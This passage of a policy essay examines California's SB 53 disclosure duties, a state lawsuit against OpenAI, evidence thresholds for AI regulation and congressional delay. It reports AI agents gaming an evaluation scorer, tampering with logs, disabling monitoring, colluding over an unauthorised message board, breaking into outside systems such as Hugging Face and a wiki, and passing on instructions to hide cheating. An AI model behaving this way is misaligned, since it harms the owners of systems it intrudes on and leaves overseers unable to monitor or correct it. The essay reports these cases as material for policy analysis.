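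The remaining kind of reportable incident, which KQED's summary omits, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Such deception is reportable even if nobody is hurt, provided that it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggested, because it covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, so the exception probably didn't apply.

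It is less clear whether the agents' conduct met the rest of this definition. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the best evidence. Two of its authors work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary in a post with the same title, within four hours the agents had found a universal way to cheat on the hacking test. They then spent days on coordinated attempts to trick the automated scorer into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments communicated through a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised.

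Tampering with logs looks like deception aimed at a developer's monitoring. OpenAI could argue that fooling a scorer is cheating in an exam rather than escaping supervision, and that nothing in the episode came near 50 deaths. But the definition concerns increased risk, not actual harm, and hundreds of agents had just attacked another company together. A cautious lawyer might well have advised OpenAI to report the episode, although the act doesn't define how much extra risk is "material".

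OpenAI may have filed a report. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, so outsiders can't tell whether it filed one. The public record supports only the conclusion that the act didn't clearly require a report.

The legislature wanted more than this, as the act's opening findings state that timely incident reports should help the government respond if models develop dangerous new capabilities. In July such a capability emerged without injuring anybody, which exposed a specification gap of the kind Shen and colleagues describe. Wiener told KQED that he still considered the act strong. He had worked with the governor on a bill the governor would sign, and he didn't consider the job finished.

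### How the other incidents came out

OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues work at its offices for six days in total. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted it. Their report gave the public much more detail than a state incident report would have, since SB 53 requires only a date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

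The investigation still depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, although the investigators also looked at activity from 26 June. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. METR has since called for outsiders to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying their users, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

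Other incidents came out without OpenAI's help, and possibly against its wishes. On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for software developers that spring. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

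OpenAI knew about the wiki and decided not to tell the public. The company said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository, only after others had reported it.

European law wouldn't clearly have required a report about the wiki either. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. Thousands of unwanted posts on an abandoned website aren't clearly either. They were still a warning, because they showed agents communicating over the open internet without permission.

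On 16 September OpenAI published its promised rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Any employee can now flag a case for the safety teams, who investigate it and decide whether to publish. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but has no deadline for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The target for simple cases is shorter than SB 53's 15 days, and the public can read the reports.

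The six reports disclosed new incidents. In October 2025, a model that couldn't find a source for its answer uploaded a file to a hosting service and later tried to cite it. In April 2026, an agent in a group instructed to use only local files put files on the public internet to share with the others. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes both cases. In a third case, an unreleased model passed on unauthorised instructions telling an agent to ignore OpenAI and hide its cheating.

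But OpenAI chose these cases itself, and warned that they don't show how often its models misbehave. They show legislators that a certain kind of failure is possible. To decide how urgent a law is, legislators would also want to know whether the failure happens once a year or once a day. The Toxics Release Inventory's annual totals could give them that sense of scale for chemicals.

The dates roughly show how long detection takes when disclosure is voluntary. OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack eight days after the end of the period it had defined. The public learned about the April file-sharing after five months and about the fake citation after eleven. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months late, according to The Indian Express. The delay was shortest when a victim had noticed the attack and could speak publicly.

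After reviewing its models' activity, OpenAI disclosed in late September that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Four nonprofits sued five AI companies on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The false report involved an Anthropic model. The plaintiffs cite news reports for all three incidents.

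### California v. OpenAI

State attorneys general could use their own legal powers to demand answers. Fifteen of them wrote to Altman on 3 August, and Alabama followed with a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for information. Alabama sought, among other things, the name of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. That request might produce useful witnesses, but it could also discourage employees from putting future warnings in writing.

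California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes this as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. The state sued on 16 November.

The complaint reveals that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and a loss of control could be anything from a stray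 file upload to a break-in.

The state still doesn't know what most of them were. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaviour (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had found.

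Both of the state's legal claims rest on laws much older than frontier AI. The first alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is for public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers a whole community. Governments have also brought public nuisance claims against polluters. No court has yet ruled on either of the state's claims.

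The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would face up to $200,000 in penalties. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for a single violation. A court might count the violations differently, and the order or the surrendered profits could matter far more than the penalties. Still, the difference in penalties suggests why a state might want a law written for this problem.

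The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, SB 53 might strengthen the attorney general's case on that point, which may be the act's most useful contribution to the affair.

### What a legal duty added

Most of the evidence about runaway agents reached the public without a disclosure duty. The table shows how it did, and whether a differently worded duty would have required a report. The fourth column applies the wider definitions in the July 2025 bill, under which a loss of control counted if it caused financial or property damage, and deception counted even if it didn't raise catastrophic risk. The last column applies a hypothetical broader rule, under which a developer must report whenever its model acts on somebody else's computer system without permission, even if it does no damage.

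| Incident | How the public learned of it | SB 53 as enacted | July 2025 wording | Rule on outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Not clearly | Probably | Yes |
| Takeover of the German wiki | Outside researchers | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Intrusion into RubyGems | Others, then OpenAI | No | If it caused damage | Yes |
| Access to Australian health data | News reports | No | If it caused damage | Yes |
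| Agents disabling OpenAI's own monitoring | OpenAI | Arguably | Yes, if they used deception | No |
| More than 80 losses of control | The state's lawsuit | Unknown | Unknown | Many, probably |

In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. This comes close to the deception that SB 53 covers.

SB 53 gave legal force to the framework that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking, and it may have made companies more careful about what they say in public. Legal pressure probably helped to reveal the figure of 80, since it came from a company that was under investigation and had received subpoenas. But the powers to investigate and subpoena are general ones that the attorney general had long before SB 53. If the state had already received a full account through incident reports, Bonta's office would have had less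 need to ask for one.

Victims, journalists, researchers and OpenAI itself uncovered a great deal within four months, and existing law then let a prosecutor demand the rest. A sceptic of regulation could fairly cite this as evidence that these routes work, but they work best when an agent leaves traces on somebody else's computer. The outsiders had found fewer incidents than OpenAI admitted to the state, and OpenAI did not disclose the wiki until researchers exposed it.

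Broader wording would have made little difference to the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI announced its role before a 15-day deadline would have expired and the public already knew that an attack had happened. But under a rule on outside systems, OpenAI could have reported the agents' April use of a public file-sharing service to the state before July, if it noticed the activity at the time. Officials would then have had a reason to ask how well the company isolated its tests.

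Even a small state office could handle eighty reports from one of the largest developers. But the nonprofits' complaint refers to press reports that companies were investigating thousands of events, which would be too many. The rule might therefore let developers combine minor cases into a monthly report. Legislators would also need more detail than the act's anonymised annual totals.

However the law defines an incident, a company can't report one it hasn't noticed. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and in July OpenAI learned of its own agents' attack from the victim. The company later admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS. A legislature could require developers to monitor their agents properly, which would make later reports more complete. But that would be a rule about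 conduct, which the disclosure-first approach would postpone until more evidence is available.

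## When a risk is clear enough to justify binding law

A legislature that postpones a rule until it has more evidence has to decide how much would be enough. It can restrict something harmless, or it can act too late, so that people get hurt while it waits for proof. Demanding stronger proof makes the first error less likely but the second more likely.

How likely a risk must be to justify a law depends on what the law would cost and how much damage it would prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a testing requirement would cost companies $1 billion and, if the danger is real, prevent $50 billion of damage. The requirement is worth having if the chance that the danger is real is more than 2%. A ban on new models might prevent the same damage but cost $25 billion. The chance would then have to be more than 50%, so the same evidence could justify the testing requirement but not the ban.

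### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a model's capabilities | The model can do a dangerous task in test conditions | Whether anyone could use this ability in practice | False alarm |
| Controlled trial with people | Access to a model changes what people achieve | Whether newer models help more | Late action |
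| Incident without great damage | A particular failure or misuse can happen in the real world | How often it happens and how bad it could get | Either |
| Large damage | The harm is possible, and how large it is | Whether AI caused it | Late action |

Developers rely mostly on capability tests, which are quick and cheap. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky explains that most of these tests use an easier task than the one people fear, such as answering biology questions rather than coaching someone through making a weapon. A model that fails the easy task probably can't manage the hard one, so the tests are better at ruling out a danger than at proving it. They can also give false reassurance if the testers don't know how to bring out the model's full abilities.

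A trial with people tests the risk more directly, but it takes months. By the time legislators read a reassuring result, companies may have replaced the models studied.

Incidents are harder to interpret. One legislator may see a near miss as a sign of worse to come, while another may see it as evidence that the safeguards work.

If a legislature waits for large damage before acting, it fails to prevent that damage, and the cause may still be unclear. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, 2026) reports that hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. The thieves hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, but security executive Ori Segal argued in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) that the other steps needed no AI. The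 loss was more than six times the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk, yet we still can't tell from the theft whether frontier models need stricter rules.

### Amodei's change of position

In January 2026, Amodei argued for starting with disclosure requirements and forecast that powerful AI could be one or two years away. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* called this gradual approach "dangerously naive" given that timeline, because governments move slowly.

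By June, Amodei wanted binding rules, and his *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains both the earlier position and the change. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might eventually help make biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but not what form these risks would take or how to test for them. He thinks a developer required to follow a fixed list written in advance might well devote 95% of its compliance effort to requirements that hardly mattered, while the list missed some of the biggest dangers. Disclosure laws left room for other rules later, though he says they were never enough, but "felt like all that was possible".

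Amodei changed his position mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. He writes that it showed frontier models could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He now wants a regulator modelled on the US aviation authority, with the power to block dangerous AI models.

He doesn't cite an attack that anyone had carried out with Mythos Preview, so his argument is based on the model's capabilities. By his own account, only the cyber risk had clearly arrived. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". Yet his proposed rules cover all three, as well as automated AI research that could speed up the others. Anthropic had observed the cyber capabilities directly, but the case for the other rules depends more on a forecast.

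His conclusion needs four premises:

1. The risk is specific enough for legislators to write a rule about it.
2. It is growing fast enough to make waiting costly.
3. Existing law doesn't reach it.
4. A law made quickly would be good enough.

The first two are much better supported for some risks than for others.

### Cyberattacks

Hacking ability is comparatively easy to specify. A tester can give a model real software and see whether it breaks in, so the test closely resembles the danger.

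The ability also seems to be growing quickly. In February OpenAI put a model in its "high" category for cyber risk for the first time. By August it had concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed "critical" risks (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

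The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but of the same kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

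That finding weakens the case for a law requiring developers to test their newest models before release. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all attacks, legislators might protect more people by making hospitals and power companies secure their systems than by requiring such tests. A rule for the largest developers might also miss the cheap open models that attackers are using. But many organisations don't take ordinary precautions, and attacks with weaker models are weak evidence of what criminals could do with one like Mythos. The evidence on cyber risk is strong enough to justify some binding rule, but it doesn't clearly favour testing before release over better defence.

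### Biological weapons

The best public trial on biology found that AI gave no significant help, but it tested models from mid-2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no scientific protocols or human help. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers.

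Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Other results were less reassuring. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was also higher in the AI group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

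So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13, about two and a half times the rate, to pass the usual 5% significance test. A trial this size could therefore have missed a doubling. Anthropic's mid-2025 estimate ranged from a doubling to a tripling. The trial's pooled range is compatible with a doubling but not a tripling, although the two sets of tasks were different.

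Developers have since had to make decisions about much stronger models. According to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached its lower biological threshold, which covers help with known types of weapon. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the higher threshold, which covers novel ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

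If legislators insist on trial evidence, they may learn about the models of 2026 only in 2027. That delay could be especially dangerous in biology because, as Amodei points out, attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse than a cyberattack. A testing requirement can be justified at a lower probability of harm when the potential harm is larger. Biology may therefore justify a binding rule sooner than cyber risk would, even though the evidence of biological risk is weaker.

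### Loss of control

The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents revealed afterward showed that AI agents can escape a test environment and break into other companies' systems without anyone telling them to. These incidents did little damage by the standards of these laws. In early November the law firm Baker Botts noted that none of the incidents leading developers had recently disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)).

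Amodei wrote in September that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. This forecast extrapolates a long way from an attack that its victim detected and stopped. It would be easier to judge if the public knew the severity of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to California.

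Loss of control is also the hardest of the three risks to specify. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict the dangers a model will pose, so a regulator that judges models one at a time will fail (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

The incidents are more useful as evidence about companies' precautions than about the likelihood of a catastrophe. OpenAI's failure to notice the July attack is good evidence that its monitoring was inadequate. Legislators can require a developer to monitor its agents and isolate its tests without first deciding whether agents could take over the internet.

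### Whether existing law is enough

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, argues in a September post that developers already have strong reasons to be careful (reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He says that a company faces enormous product liability if its model enables a destructive cyberattack, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably.

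The federal government can also act against a model without a new statute. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. California's lawsuit against OpenAI likewise relies on laws much older than frontier AI.

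These examples are evidence that the law can reach AI companies, but not that it requires enough precaution beforehand. An order about who may use two models doesn't set testing requirements for other developers, and the California suit came four months after the attack. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation because he thinks neither is enough alone. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that liability by itself doesn't give companies the right incentives.

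### Whether a quick law would be good enough

Amodei's old argument against early rules still applies, since a list of requirements written in 2026 could miss the biggest dangers of 2028. He therefore proposes limiting the rules to a few serious risks and having qualified outsiders do the testing.

That helps only if the tests are meaningful. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its separate voluntary policy. Westover and Sheffield fear that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, a hurried law could waste money and falsely reassure people.

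A quick law seems most likely to work for cyber risk, where testers can measure something close to the danger. For loss of control, a quick law requiring monitoring and secure test environments would depend less on unsolved scientific problems than one requiring proof that a model is safe. The premise is therefore plausible for some of the rules Amodei wants, but he hasn't established it for all of them.

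### The dispute over haste in 2026

These questions became urgent on 12 September, when Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. The House of Representatives had one week of work left before a break until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

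House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed what he called an emergency moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. He said in an interview that companies were free to slow down if they wanted to (TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He also wanted lawmakers to understand the problem and work with the companies before choosing rules (NDTV's *US Lawmakers Agree AI Needs Regulation, Differ On How To Do It*). On 29 September he said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary (Stan, 2026, *'I hope it's voluntary'*). Leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House the same day.

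Johnson had a reasonable point about timing, since a major law written in a week would probably contain mistakes. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, accused him of moving too slowly but didn't name specific restrictions when an interviewer asked for them. But members of both parties had already introduced bills in July on audits and on shutting down dangerous models, and neither bill was a moratorium. The argument about China is weaker against these bills than against a halt, because a company can keep developing a model while outsiders assess it.

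President Trump rejected the warnings altogether. He called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The best argument for his view is that the takeover is a prediction, while the benefits of AI and America's lead over China are already visible. But some of what the companies warned about had already happened in July, and a legislature can respond to those events without believing that AI will take over the world.

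Trump thinks regulation would ruin the companies asking for it, but Sacks thinks it would protect them from competitors and suspects that this is why they want it. In August he predicted that a federal regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval, according to Kahn. When Amodei proposed more detailed rules in November, Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that large developers could absorb the fixed costs but businesses making small custom models could not.

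This objection is serious for any rule that covers small models, but weaker against Anthropic's draft bill, which would apply only to the largest developers. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI suspects Anthropic of a different kind of self-interest. He says that, whatever Amodei's essays recommend, the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. If he is right, the public should worry more about mild rules that displace stronger state laws than about strict rules that crush startups.

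Sacks also told the companies to slow down without waiting for permission. Amodei partly did so, delaying a major stage of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and Amodei argues that only a law can make every developer comply.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is advancing quickly but expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly it affects society. They also expect highly capable models to be widely available, including to people who want to misuse them, which would limit what rules for a few developers could achieve. They would put more of the effort into better monitoring of AI systems, stronger protection for critical infrastructure and, above all, resilience, meaning the ability to limit the harm when those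 defences fail. Institutions would need serious reform to do this well.

They are also sceptical of some evidence of rapid progress, because most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers. When they gave frontier agents open-ended research to do, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Their position fits the British findings on cyberattacks well, and it doesn't rule out binding law, since a legislature may well need a statute to make a water company secure its computers.

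Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Common Dreams reported that Sanders compared the industry to a car speeding towards a cliff, whose driver has to brake and not merely slow down. The argument is strongest if Westover and Sheffield are right that no test can establish that a model is safe. In that case, lawmakers who wait for clear evidence could end up acting only after a disaster.

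In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are so large. He also believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A ban would still require officials to agree on how to measure a model's abilities, because Sanders's office defined superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance.

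### Deciding in advance what evidence should trigger action

Settling the response before the evidence arrives can limit these arguments. An **if-then commitment** states that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay the model until certain protections are in place. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, or regulators can enforce them.

In an example from Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, the trigger is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could then offer the model only in a form from which even determined users reliably failed to extract such advice. It would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't release the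 model or even keep it. Karnofsky's follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposes six capabilities that might deserve this kind of preparation.

People who disagree about whether or when a dangerous capability will appear can accept the same commitment. Those who expect it next year expect the protections to follow soon, while those who think it will never appear expect companies to pay for little more than some tests. Developers also learn what they need to prepare, and can hire security staff before they build the dangerous model.

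A trigger for binding law is hard to choose because the ideal experiment would have novices try to build and release a real weapon with an AI model's help, which nobody can allow. Legislators would have to choose a substitute, and the biology trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. Its results would not have met a trigger that required a statistically significant rise in the number of people completing the whole sequence, but they would have met one that required, for every task, at least an 80% probability that AI helped people get further, since the estimates ran from 81% to 96%. Legislators could tell in advance which trigger was stricter, but not which would better predict an attack.

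Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by making the protections compulsory when tests show a model getting close to the dangerous capability. This makes late action less likely but false alarms more likely, a tradeoff that is probably good when the risk is biological weapons and worse when the harm is repairable.

People may also stop taking a trigger seriously once a model reaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise made in 2020 to pause development if AI appeared to behave deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. The essay argues that models have now done or nearly done everything on its list, and that companies should pause as if they had made the promise. Nobody had agreed to those conditions, but four leading developers have weakened or abandoned real promises to pause. A company would find it harder to escape a trigger in a statute.

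Even a statute has to specify who decides whether a model has met the trigger. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned an ability that OpenAI admitted it couldn't measure definitively. A developer in that position has a strong commercial reason to conclude that its model is just below the threshold, so a legal trigger would work much better if someone other than the developer ran the test.

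## What slows legislatures down

Most of the delay in passing a law can come after lawmakers agree that something needs to be done. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The attack on Hugging Face that July gave members of Congress a concrete reason to act, but by early December they still hadn't passed a safety law for frontier AI.

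### The course of one bill

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Legislators publish such drafts for comment before formally introducing a bill. The 269-page text combined safety duties for the largest frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI. It also covered cybersecurity, research, schools and jobs.

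Each House committee handles certain subjects, and the Speaker sends a bill to every committee whose subjects it touches. The draft AI legislation was so broad that, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its drafters therefore split it into 11 bills.

The uncontroversial parts moved quickly. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills, some of them older than the draft. No bill received more than one vote against it, according to the committee Republicans' record. One bill would give the federal office that tests AI models a permanent legal basis, and another would set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. None would impose a safety duty on a developer. By mid-September the full House hadn't voted on any of them.

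The safety duties went into the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, described the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no other action. On 16 September, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a planned recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

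Then Democrats won both chambers in the election on 3 November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let stronger state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. By the end of November she hadn't released the full text. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, was drafting a rival bill on testing, audits and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

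The FRONTIER Act will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, because every unfinished bill dies when a new Congress begins. This rule delays even popular bills. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills, including one to give researchers access to shared computing power (Axios, 2024). That Congress ended without enacting it. The committee approved a new version by 29 votes to none in June 2026, 21 months after approving the first.

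### The number of people who can stop a bill

In political science, a **veto player** is a person or group that must agree before a law can change. George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that change becomes harder when there are more veto players and their preferences are further apart. Adding a veto player makes no difference, however, if someone more reluctant already has to agree.

A federal bill in the United States can be blocked at several stages. A committee chair can usually stop it by never scheduling a vote. In the Senate, members can keep debating a bill indefinitely, and on most bills it takes 60 of the 100 senators to end the debate. A bill with 55 supporters therefore has enough votes to pass but may never reach the final vote. The president can then veto a bill that both chambers approve.

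A simple model shows why winning an election may change little. Suppose positions on AI regulation run from 0 (no federal duties) to 10 (a ban on frontier development). Current law is at 0, and each veto player prefers whichever option is closer to their own position. A veto player at 4 would accept any law up to 8, because 8 is as far from 4 as 0 is.

If the decisive member of the House is at 4, the 60th senator at 3 and the president at 1, the strongest laws they would accept are at 8, 6 and 2, so nothing beyond 2 can pass. If an election moves the decisive House member to 7, the limit is still 2. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, but that raises the limit only if the members who complete those majorities want a stronger law than the president does. If they are at 1.5, the limit rises to 3. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Keith Krehbiel uses this kind of reasoning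 to explain why so many popular proposals fail.

The table applies these thresholds to the new Congress, assuming that everyone votes. The seat totals come from Lau and colleagues.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 259 | 56 |
| Votes to pass a bill | 218 | 51 |
| Votes to end debate | No equivalent | 60 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed to override, if all Democrats agree | 31 | 11 |

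Democrats will need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills and eleven to override a veto by President Trump. The new majority can schedule hearings and demand documents without his approval. The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026) notes that committee chairs can open investigations without a floor vote. Congress may therefore get better at collecting evidence sooner than at passing laws.

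Divided government doesn't always produce deadlock. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that between 1946 and 1990 Congress passed about as many important laws when the parties shared power as when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Bills that both parties want can easily get the 60 votes needed to advance in the Senate. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill on energy permits and data centres, only two months after its introduction, according to Crowell & Moring.

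The model also leaves out bargaining. A president who wants very little regulation might accept more of it in return for something else. Obernolte and Trahan offered such a trade, in which safety advocates would get audits and disclosure, and companies would get relief from state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports the sponsors' argument that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". After the election, House Democrats no longer needed Republican votes, so they had less reason to give companies that relief. But the Senate's 60-vote rule and the president's veto remain, and the trade might have got a bill past both.

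### The dispute over state laws

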